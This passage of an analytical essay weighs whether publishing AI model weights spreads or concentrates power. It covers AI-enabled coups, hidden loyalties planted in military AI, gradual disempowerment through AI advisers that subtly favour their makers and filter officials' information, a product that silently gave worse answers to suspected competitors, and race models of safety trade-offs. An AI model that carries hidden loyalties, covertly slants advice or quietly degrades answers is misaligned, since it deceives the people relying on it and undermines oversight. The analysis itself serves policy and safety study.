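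The mechanisms can also work together. A president with exclusive access to a superhuman AI adviser could ask it how to get personally loyal robots into the army, and whether they were loyal enough yet for the president to risk a coup.

### Losing power without a coup

A small group might gain control gradually, without anyone breaking the law. Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, describes how this could happen through the economy. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people do more valuable work and pay more tax. If AI does most of the work and a few AI companies pay most of the tax, that reason disappears. Similarly, governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue often become less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. Citizens could still vote, but technology might change so much between elections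 that voting had little effect.

To resist, people would also need to understand what was happening. Hadshar thinks this could become harder if companies develop AI in secret and events move too fast for anyone without the best systems to follow. By then, many people might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. In her invented scenario, AI systems from two companies draft most of a powerful government council's proposals by 2035 and filter the information its other members receive. The companies' executives never need to seize control of the council openly, although they could.

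This weakens the distinction between a dominant seller and a ruler. The law restrains a monopolist only while the government is able and willing to enforce it, and a government that gets most of its revenue and advice from that monopolist may be neither. Hadshar calls the economic routes quite speculative and says researchers have studied the threat to public understanding even less.

### Why it could last

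Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, populations revolted or foreign armies invaded. Hadshar argues that AI could weaken all three checks. A government run by AI could pursue a dead ruler's aims indefinitely. Strikes lose their force when nobody needs the strikers' labour, and uprisings fail against an automated army. And if one regime dominated the world, no foreign power could threaten it.

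That last condition is more likely to hold if the coup happens in the country that leads in AI. Davidson doubts that the United States would try to dominate everyone else as long as power within it remains divided, partly because American companies would compete to sell AI abroad and drive down its price. A dictator could order all of them to charge extortionate prices instead.

How long the regime lasts has a large effect on an expected-value calculation. Let p be the probability that a small group seizes power, h the harm its rule does each year compared with the alternative, and r the chance each year that it falls. On average it will last 1 ÷ r years, so:

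Expected loss = p × h ÷ r

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10 per cent and h is 1 unit. If the regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, it lasts 20 years on average and the expected loss is 2. If AI cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent, the regime lasts 1,000 years on average and the expected loss is 100. Even if p were only 1 per cent, the expected loss from the longer dictatorship would be 10, five times that from the shorter but more likely one.

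The result depends on how much weight the distant future gets. If only the next fifty years count, and p is again 10 per cent, the loss is about 1.8 without permanence and 4.9 with it. Permanence still makes the outcome worse, but by a factor of less than three instead of fifty.

The yearly harm from concentrated power is also uncertain. Hadshar concedes that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to repress people, and that AI might make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it. Concentrated power could also reduce the risk of war between great powers. She doesn't find these points very persuasive, partly because people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits.

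### How likely it is

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but described the number as "very made up". He considered some of the necessary conditions likely, such as a handful of companies developing superintelligent AI. He gave about 40 per cent each to somebody deciding to do something egregious and to the plan working. Together these make about 16 per cent, and the remaining conditions lower the estimate further. He then wondered whether 10 per cent was too low, because a coup could come through either a company or a president.

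Another interview, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), also covered his estimates. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, summarised them in his introduction to that show's version as roughly 10 per cent over the next thirty years, compared with perhaps 2 per cent without AI, a difference of about 8 percentage points. The agreement between the two interviews doesn't independently confirm the estimates, because both figures come from the same person.

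A coup might not lead to a lasting concentration of power. Hadshar notes that there may be a long path from seizing one government to making all the important decisions about the future. If, for illustration, one coup in three led to permanent rule, a 10 per cent chance of a coup would mean about a 3 per cent chance of permanent rule by that route. Any chance of permanent rule coming about gradually would add to this.

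There are good reasons to expect lower figures. Voters, the media and most people who are powerful today would lose out if a small group took over, so they have reason to resist if they can see it coming. Automated research may speed up progress only slightly, in which case rivals would stay close behind the leader. Davidson thinks even two independent developers would provide much of the protection, because an army could let one company's AI control a robot and give the other company's AI the power to shut the robot down. Armed forces may also adopt autonomous weapons slowly. Both kinds of loyal AI are dangerous mainly after governments or armies have deployed them widely, so a slow rollout would give legislators time to write rules about whom the machines obey.

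But these safeguards could all fail for the same reason. Very rapid progress would widen the leader's advantage, push armies to deploy systems before testing them properly, and give legislators too little time to respond. Suppose institutions, rivals and slow adoption each have a 30 per cent chance of failing to stop an attempted seizure. The chance that all three fail is 2.7 per cent if the failures are independent, but closer to 30 per cent if rapid progress causes all of them.

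## Whether publishing a model spreads power

If close rivals are a safeguard against a seizure of power, giving everybody the same model is one way to keep them close. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. In a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, he said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have powers that others lacked.

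A more recent version of the argument is about permission. Konwinski describes a 2026 policy under which Anthropic's product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. No developer can degrade answers in this way for someone running a downloaded copy.

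Releasing a model spreads power only if outsiders can run it, the model is close enough to the best ones to change what outsiders can do, and no other scarce resource decides who wins. All three conditions hold to some extent, but the last is the most doubtful.

### Who can run the model

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of files would take about twenty H100s. A large company can buy that many, but most of the people openness is supposed to empower cannot.

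People with limited hardware can run smaller models. Mozilla identified the best open model for each level of hardware, using a general index on which the leading closed model scored about 60. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored twenty-three points below it.

People who own no hardware can also gain some independence by renting a large open model from a host other than its developer. But they still depend on the companies that own the data centres, and a government could order all the hosts in its territory to stop running the model.

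Running a model also takes engineers and supporting software. In a survey of developers that the research firm SlashData ran for Mozilla, 79 per cent used open models, but only 51 per cent had put one into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. The most common difficulty was the cost of infrastructure and computing, mentioned by 27 per cent, while 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Large companies were barely more likely than small ones to get open models into production, so a bigger budget doesn't seem to solve the problem, which Mozilla attributes to immature tools and support.

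### Whether the model is good enough

How good an open model has to be depends on what people want it for. A firm that wants a cheaper supplier only needs a model that can do its work. If Kimi K3 can do that work, OpenAI and Anthropic have less freedom to raise their prices, even if the firm never switches. But an army defending its networks against an attacker with a better model might lose because its own model is four months behind.

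The gap also varies by task. In Mozilla's September comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8 on a test of work in a computer terminal. On professional tasks graded by experts, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on an Elo scale. If the scale works as it does in chess, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. The vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), Asawa and Gonzalez doubt that regulators would accept the publication of a model as capable as the best closed ones, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a model once it is published. Weaker open models would avoid that problem, but Asawa and Gonzalez think they would not resolve the consolidation of power. Their view seems right if the fear is that somebody will use the best model to seize a government. It is less convincing for prices and terms of service,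 because customers can bargain by threatening to switch to a slightly worse model that nobody can take away from them.

One proposal is to create publicly minded institutions that do frontier research and share knowledge without always publishing weights. Konwinski similarly wants a research commons with its own large supply of computing power. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

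### When computing power decides

Bostrom argues that if all AI developers had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power, and possibly in data. Openness would then shift the advantage to whoever owns the most computers.

He was writing about developers who continuously publish their source code and scientific ideas. People who use published weights also avoid the cost of training, but they still have to pay for computers to run the model. Those computers matter more as AI takes over more of the work, because an organisation with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies.

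Whether publishing a model concentrates power depends on who had the advantage before. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding up the results, which gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is 1 if one participant has everything and 0.01 if a hundred participants have equal shares.

Suppose three actors hold 50, 30 and 20 units of computing power, and one of them has a model that gets three times as much work out of each unit. If the largest actor has this model, the three can do 150, 30 and 20 units of work, or 75, 15 and 10 per cent of the total.

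Index if the largest actor withholds its model = 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595

If the largest actor publishes the model, everyone becomes equally efficient and the shares return to 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

Index after publication = 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38

| Who has the better model | Work each actor can do if it is withheld | Index if withheld | Index if published | Top actor's share if withheld | Top actor's share if published |
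|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest actor | 150, 30, 20 | 0.595 | 0.38 | 75% | 50% |
| The middle actor | 50, 90, 20 | 0.430 | 0.38 | 56% | 50% |
| The smallest actor | 50, 30, 60 | 0.357 | 0.38 | 43% | 50% |

Publication raises concentration if the smallest actor has the better model. That actor falls from first place to last because it gives away the only thing that let it compete with better-equipped rivals. But if its edge were more than about 3.9 times, the smallest actor would be so dominant that publishing its model would lower the index.

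Most releases in 2026 have come from developers who were behind the leader, so they don't match any of these cases. Suppose the largest actor still has its threefold edge, the middle actor has a model 2.5 times as efficient as the ordinary one, and the smallest actor has only the ordinary one. The index is then 0.475. If the middle actor publishes its model, the smallest adopts it, the largest keeps its own because it is better, and the index falls to 0.405. Releases like Kimi K3 therefore probably spread some power, since the leading developer has the least use for them.

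Newcomers can matter even more than the existing competitors. In the earlier example, the smallest actor had a threefold edge, and its release raised the index from 0.357 to 0.38. If the release also lets in many small organisations that own computers but could never have built a model, just over 3 units of computing power between them would cancel the rise, and 25 units would lower the index to about 0.245.

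But the newcomers may not own their computers. If the largest actor builds those 25 units and rents them out, and we attribute power to whoever owns the machines, the index rises to 0.443. This is reasonable in a crisis, when the owner could cut off its customers' access. In ordinary times it exaggerates the owner's power, because a cloud company that wants to keep its customers has little say over what they do.

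The index also doesn't show who the actors are. Bostrom notes that computing power is fairly widely distributed across countries, that money can buy it, and that governments can control it to some extent. Finding a decisive algorithm depends more on luck, and one small group might do it. He thinks a single company is more likely to gain a large advantage through such a discovery than by acquiring most of the world's computers. So if hardware is the bottleneck, people who would rather leave influence with existing governments, elites and the public than with a surprise winner have a reason to favour openness. That outcome will appeal less to people who think the present distribution of wealth and power is unjust.

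If computers are plentiful and the missing ingredient is an idea, openness helps small groups instead. A closed project must make every discovery itself, which favours large teams. Bostrom illustrates this with a model in which k ideas are missing and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. The probability that n researchers find all of them within y years is:

(1 − e^(−r × n × y))^k

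Suppose r × y is 0.1, so a lone researcher has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any particular idea in the time available, and a team of ten has a 63 per cent chance. If only one idea is missing, the team is about seven times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If three are missing, it is nearly 300 times as likely. Publishing two of the three ideas would raise the lone researcher's chance from less than 0.1 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

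Bostrom described a model, which he admitted was too simple to be realistic, in which openness could help a small group gain control of the future. The danger arises if enough hardware already exists and one last invention would make AI capabilities grow explosively. He didn't know whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, so he was unsure whether openness would strengthen those who are already powerful. He still expected openness to make a monopoly by one developer less likely, because more developers would stay near the front.

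Konwinski says a frontier model now costs billions, which suggests that hardware is the tighter constraint. But a discovery that made training much cheaper could change this quickly.

### Who gets the use, the revenue and the control

Mozilla reported in 2026 that open models accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4 per cent of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same research for the revenue figure but puts the share of use at 20 per cent, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

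Both shares of use are uncertain. Mozilla combined a developer survey with data from the marketplace OpenRouter (Carey, *Mozilla Report*). OpenRouter has no record of companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run a model on their own machines, and its customers may be unusually ready to switch to a cheaper model. Open models handled roughly a third of its tokens in late 2025 and a majority by the following summer (NeuronFeed, *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*). This is good evidence that open models are popular among OpenRouter's customers, but weak evidence for Krikorian's statement in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that open models do a third of the world's AI work. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for openness.

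If open models have a third of the use and 4 per cent of the revenue, closed models earn about twelve times as much per unit of use. If open models have only 20 per cent of the use, closed models earn about six times as much. Users of open models may be keeping the money they would otherwise have paid, so low revenue doesn't show that release has failed to spread power. But it does leave the developers of open models with less money to train their next models.

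Large American companies still seem to depend on a few suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that three providers handled about 88 per cent of US enterprises' use of language models through APIs. Even if the three had equal shares, the concentration index would be at least 0.26, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) uses the estimate to argue for open-weight models, and its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops them. The estimate comes from a 2025 report, so it predates Kimi K3, and it leaves out companies that run open models on their own servers.

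Open-model development looks less concentrated in figures from Hugging Face, the platform where most developers publish their open models. Hugging Face (2026) says that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while industry's share of development fell from around 70 per cent to 37 per cent. However, Hugging Face has an interest in showing that its platform is lively and diverse, and an independent developer's model may be a modified copy of one that a large company trained. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), from a research programme that Nvidia supports, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Nvidia among the largest contributors of open models.

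These figures are compatible if releasing a model has different effects upstream, where companies make chips and train the original models, and downstream, where others adapt the models and build products. Publishing the weights lets many more people take part downstream, but a few companies still do most of the work upstream. A neutral assessment of both effects would be useful, but the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no separate chapter on market concentration.

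Making one product open may even benefit companies that make money from related ones. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* gives the example of Android, whose code is open and which runs on about 67 per cent of the world's mobile devices. Google makes money from Android through search and its app store, which are not open. Similarly, PyTorch, which is free software, helped more people build AI models and so increased demand for the chips that run them. Amazon, which rents out computers, has a similar incentive to publish Ergo.

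Krikorian expects control to move to the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can see, remember and do. One developer could use an open model to build a scam-call operation, and another could use the same model to build a nurses' advice line. He compares users of closed harnesses to farmers who bought their tractors outright and found that the manufacturer still controlled the software. If a company's AI agent stores years of customers' records in a format no other product can read, those customers are stuck with it even if the model inside is open.

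A company could also gain power by owning the platform where people download models. In September 2026 Nvidia, which has the largest share of the AI chip market, agreed to buy one such platform, Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two unnamed sources cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department routinely asks such questions about mergers, and they are not evidence of wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the platform will stay open to the whole industry and will not require Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. He also promoted July's open letter against restricting open models.

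The deal should close in the first half of 2027. Nvidia would then own the main platform for distributing open models as well as selling most of the chips that run them. It would have much less control than the developer of a closed model, because people could keep the copies they had already downloaded and set up another site. It could still influence which new models people find first and how well those models run on competitors' chips.

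### What release does to each route to power

Publishing a model most directly affects exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A company gets little advantage over its rivals from a model they can all download. But it can publish one model and keep a better one to itself, as Google and OpenAI already do.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and publishes each one when its successor is ready. Outsiders would always be four months behind the company. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, that four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The company could then have a decisive advantage while publishing every model it made.

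A rule requiring release would do little about unpublished internal models unless it also limited how long a company could use them alone. Requiring companies to report what their internal models can do would address the problem more directly. But Bostrom points out that openness about capabilities also helps a government see when to take over a leading project. He thinks openness about science and code has the opposite effect, because it spreads AI development across more organisations and countries and leaves less for any one government to seize. If the main fear is that a government will merge the leading projects and control the result, this is a reason to publish the technology itself.

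Developers can also stop publishing. Bostrom notes that a policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can later reverse it. A company might publish its models for years, while they are too weak to determine who holds power, and then withhold the first one powerful enough to do so.

Publishing a model has a smaller and less certain effect on hidden loyalties. Outsiders who have the weights can test the model for as long as they like and examine its internal workings without the developer's permission. They can also keep copies. A plotter could delete a closed model before anyone invented a test that exposed its hidden loyalty, but could not delete every copy of a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

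People inspecting the weights may still miss a well-hidden loyalty, particularly if the developer keeps the training data private. The army may also be using a different version from the published one, in which case inspecting the public model would prove little about the model in its robots. A government buyer could ask for private access to the exact weights it was deploying, which would provide much of the same benefit.

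Releasing a model could even help a hidden loyalty spread, by making an army's AI systems less varied. Bostrom warns that openness may lead different laboratories to build on the same code and algorithms, so that their systems share flaws. If several military suppliers started from one popular open model, a loyalty concealed in it might survive in all their products. Using one company's AI to check another's would offer less protection if both were built from the same model.

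Publishing a model does very little to stop a leader from replacing soldiers and officials with AI that always obeys, since citizens who download the robots' software don't gain control of the robots. In some countries, publishing could make matters worse. An autocrat who relies on a foreign company's hosted model can lose access if the company objects to how he uses it. Published weights remove that risk, although he may be able to buy a similar model elsewhere.

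The effect on gradual loss of power is more mixed. An open model would give people an alternative to AI advisers that favour their makers, and no company could alter it remotely. Cheap open models could also limit the share of the economy's income going to a few AI developers. But they would not make governments depend on their citizens' work again, and data centre owners might replace AI developers as the main taxpayers.

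## How openness affects the speed of progress and the race between developers

A release that keeps rivals close to the leader also affects how fast they all make progress. Buterin cares more about openness's other effects, but speed determines how long people have to make advanced AI safe. So it is worth asking whether openness speeds up progress and whether faster progress would be good.

### One open developer, or a rule for all of them

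Bostrom thinks the effect of openness on the speed of progress depends on who chooses it. If one laboratory publishes more than makes commercial sense, perhaps out of altruism, he thinks progress plausibly speeds up, because other researchers can build on its work without repeating it and rivals can still charge for their own work.

The effect of a law or professional norm that pushes every developer towards openness is harder to judge, and Bostrom could not say whether it would help or hinder progress overall. Firms pay for research partly because they expect to earn the money back before competitors catch up, so if everyone may copy every result, some research may lose its funding. But firms would still have other reasons to do research. Copying takes time, so an inventor stays ahead for a while. Some firms, like the data centre owners who back free software, profit from related products.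 Talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish. A general rule would also reduce duplicated work and patent disputes.

Kimi K3 doesn't fit Bostrom's optimistic case very well, even though Moonshot published it by choice. Bostrom is most confident about openness in theory and research methods, and less confident about openness in products that compete directly with commercial ones, as K3 does. He cites an economic model in which a philanthropist's free inventions can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

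### Whether free models starve the frontier

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, made a similar argument about AI in July 2026. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and said they deter further capital spending on AI. As Chizhik (2026) explains in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, Ball thinks open models spread AI to users about as fast as closed ones do but slow the improvement of the best models. His reason is that investors won't pay for an expensive training run if a free download will soon match the result. He thinks that eventually only governments might pay for frontier models.

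Ball's employer competes with open models, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. He had described the mechanism a month earlier, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, saying that a new model earns good margins for only a few months, until competitors catch up. He was complaining about government delays to new models, and the competitors he had in mind could be closed as well as open, so open weights can explain only part of the pressure on margins.

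Prices are falling fast. *Open vs. closed models* (2026), published by the asset manager Vontobel, quotes a venture firm's estimate that the cost of a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year. At that rate, it falls by slightly more than half in four months. But cheaper hardware also contributes to the decline, so the estimate doesn't show how much open weights have reduced anyone's profits.

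Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that free products don't necessarily deter investment. Linux does many of the same things as Windows, and companies built much of the cloud industry on it. Free models pose little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and customers who switch have decided that the best models aren't worth the extra money. This is a good defence of open competition, but it doesn't refute Ball, because progress at the frontier could still slow down if customers switch. Stout also gives no figures on investment.

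*How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on LessWrong, offers a simple way to calculate the effect. The post assumes that customers pay a closed company only for the improvement over the best free model:

Revenue = customers × days × (value of the closed model − value of the free model)

Suppose, for illustration, that the company's current model is worth 60 a day to a customer and an upgrade would be worth 70.

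| Value of the best free model | Daily revenue per customer without the upgrade | With the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 55 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 65 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the free model improves from 50 to 55, that costs the company money but does not reduce its incentive to upgrade. The incentive weakens only when the free model overtakes the company's current one.

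This ignores that the free model may later catch up with the upgrade too. Suppose the upgrade costs $2 billion and brings in $600 million a month until a free model matches it. The company makes $400 million if its lead lasts four months, but loses $200 million if it lasts three. Ball's argument therefore depends on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI's estimates of that lag have not shrunk since October 2025, so open models don't seem to be putting increasing pressure on the leaders.

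Open models may also bring in new competitors. One example, from the discussion of the LessWrong post, is a government that has given up on catching the leaders. If its researchers learn enough from an open model to get close, it may decide to spend much more on AI. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* also predicts that open weights will help researchers outside the AI companies advance capabilities, and describes the loss of investment as a more speculative effect. A release probably speeds up work outside the leading companies, but it is unclear whether it slows the leaders by more than that.

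### What an earlier arrival is worth

Bostrom argues that if openness brings advanced AI sooner, the value of this depends on whether people alive today matter more than future generations. Almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year, so if AI eventually prevents most deaths, even a short delay means many more people die. People who give priority to the living therefore have a strong reason to want it soon. If future people count equally, a few years' delay matters little compared with the chance of losing the whole future.

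A rough calculation shows how far apart these views are. Suppose openness brings AI forward by a year and saves 1 per cent of people now alive, but the hurry also raises the chance that AI kills everyone. The two effects balance when:

Added risk of extinction = 1% ÷ (1 + future people ÷ present people)

Someone who counts only the living would accept up to 1 percentage point of added risk, while someone who expects 100 future people for each person alive today, and counts them equally, would accept only about 0.01 points. These numbers are illustrative, and many time-neutral estimates of the future population would be far larger.

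The time-neutral view doesn't always favour delay, because advanced AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If those carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and AI would eliminate that risk, getting AI a year earlier would justify an added risk of about 0.11 percentage points. But faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI. Bostrom notes that safety researchers already share much of their work, so more openness may speed up capabilities more than safety.

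He considers all these effects fairly weak, since a small increase in openness would not change the speed of progress by much. He worries more about how openness would change the competition between developers near the end of the race.

### Losing the room to pause

Suppose a laboratory has built a very powerful AI but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. If its nearest rival is a year behind, the laboratory can do this work and keep its lead. But if the rival is only four months behind, the laboratory would lose its lead by pausing, possibly to a less careful developer. The same problem arises if making the AI safe also makes it perform worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a large lead could accept.

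Openness shrinks these leads and adds competitors. With more developers near the frontier, at least one is more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

In 2026 the lag between open and closed models was already shorter than the pause in this example. But a release affects how long the leader can pause only if it brings the nearest rival closer. If another closed company is one month behind the leader, that company limits the pause, and an open model four months behind hardly matters. Open developers might also slow down if the leader did, because a developer that learns from the leader's models can't easily overtake a leader that has stopped. Stout reports that a White House official alleged Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

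### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

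Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest leads the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up could win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it. It will therefore hold back only if:

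s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If openness cuts the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

The model also covers teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety improves its chance of winning, but runs an extra risk in the one case out of n when it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of s = μ ÷ (e × n), where n is the number of teams. If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The table below applies the formulas for all three versions with μ = 2, an illustrative value.

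| Teams and enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams and more enmity between them usually increase the risk. The researchers were surprised to find that risk can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. But adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, because the weak teams that take risks are then less likely to win.

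Publishing a powerful model can bring in more teams, show everyone what the publisher can do, and narrow the differences in capability, which lowers μ. These changes usually raise the risk. But sharing may also reduce enmity, since developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. If a release turns two bitter rivals into five teams that have half the enmity and know each other's capabilities, the risk rises only from 42 to 45 per cent. If the release also halves μ, the risk reaches 67 per cent.

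The finding about information is the least reliable, because each team in the model makes a single choice and cannot respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race over time, in which rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarizes that work as finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Not knowing rivals' capabilities removes a temptation to gamble, but it also prevents a developer from checking whether those rivals are keeping an agreement.

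### When complete openness ends the race

Gan's model suggests that partial openness and complete openness can have opposite effects. In it, several laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prize for all of them. Each laboratory therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger.

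In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. These figures assume a very high starting risk, though Gan also tests a starting risk of 25 per cent. Two racing laboratories take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four take about 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance. In this model, if openness only adds another laboratory to the race, it makes the race faster and more dangerous.

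If every laboratory publishes every finding at once, however, research by any of them moves all of them forward together, so none can win the prize by hurrying, and each weighs the full danger. They slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Bostrom worried that a general rule of openness would remove the reward for being first. In Gan's model, removing that reward is the main benefit, because the model includes a high chance of catastrophe and leaves out what consumers lose by waiting.

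Real releases fall well short of Gan's ideal. Gan points out that they arrive late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever the companies publish. In the calibration, each month of lead improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, so a four-month delay before publication would still improve its odds by about 35 per cent. Published weights also reveal less than the ideal requires.

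The leaders would not choose complete openness for themselves either. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. Publishing brings a developer help from outsiders but also helps its rivals, so it improves the developer's position only if the developer gains more than its best rival does.

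Suppose three developers have made 100, 90 and 70 units of progress. If the leader publishes, it gains 3 units from outside contributions and the runner-up gains 8. This would cut its lead from 10 to 5, so it stays closed. If the developer in last place publishes, it gains 5 units and the leader gains only 1, because the leader has little to learn from it. This narrows the gap between them from 30 to 26, so the last-place developer benefits from publishing.

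This fits 2026 fairly well, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keeping their flagship models closed while Moonshot and Mistral published theirs. It also suggests that modest incentives for openness would mostly attract developers that are already behind. Mladenovic and colleagues define the socially desirable outcome as the one with the most scientific progress, and by that measure society loses 11 units when the leader stays closed. But their model leaves out accidents, so it cannot show whether those 11 units would be worth having.

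### A lead for pausing or for ruling

The case for letting a leading developer keep a large enough lead to pause assumes that it will use the lead well. Bostrom says that a careful developer may need to do more than pause, because its lead will run out and a less careful rival could then build the dangerous system. He suggests that the leader could use its time to achieve enough global coordination to prevent this permanently, for instance by forming a singleton. A company able to do that could also take power for itself, and nobody else would be close enough to stop it.

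Let a be the chance that a leader uses a longer lead for safety, and x the resulting fall in the chance of disaster. Let b be the added chance that it uses the lead to take lasting control, and y the harm of this as a fraction of the harm of a disaster. The longer lead is worth having only if:

a × x > b × y

Suppose a is 30 per cent, x is 10 percentage points and b is 5 per cent. The gain is then equivalent to 3 percentage points of disaster risk. If permanent rule is as bad as a disaster, the loss is 5 points and the lead is harmful on balance. If it is half as bad, the loss is 2.5 points and the lead is barely worth having. People who trust the present leaders will choose a higher a and a lower b than people who don't, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle the disagreement before the lead exists.

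Both concerns appeared in open letters within a few days of each other in July 2026. The letter that Microsoft (2026) organised in favour of open weights warned that reliance on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". In Anthropic's response, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States (Willison, 2026). The next day he joined more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies in signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

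Amodei's positions are consistent if the United States uses its lead to slow down safely, or if its rivals agree to slow down too. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools that such an agreement would need. An agreement would avoid much of the problem of trusting a leader, because developers under a common limit could all slow down without any of them first getting far ahead. In Gan's model, a common limit also achieves much more than restraint by one laboratory, whose rivals would slow down only partly. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast each company develops AI.

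Published weights would make an international limit on AI development harder to enforce, because people outside the agreement could continue from the last model released. How far they got would depend on their computing power. If frontier research still needs large data centres, governments could monitor those, and openness would do little to undermine the agreement. But if a small group could make rapid progress with a downloaded model and a few machines, inspectors would have much less to find.

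## The benefits and harms a release adds to what already exists

A published model helps and harms people directly, whatever its effect on the race between developers. A hospital may use it to summarise patients' records, and criminals may use it to break into the hospital's computer systems. Both could have done some of this without the release, so an estimate of the release's effects has to compare what they can do with the model to what they could do without it.

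### The same question about two threats

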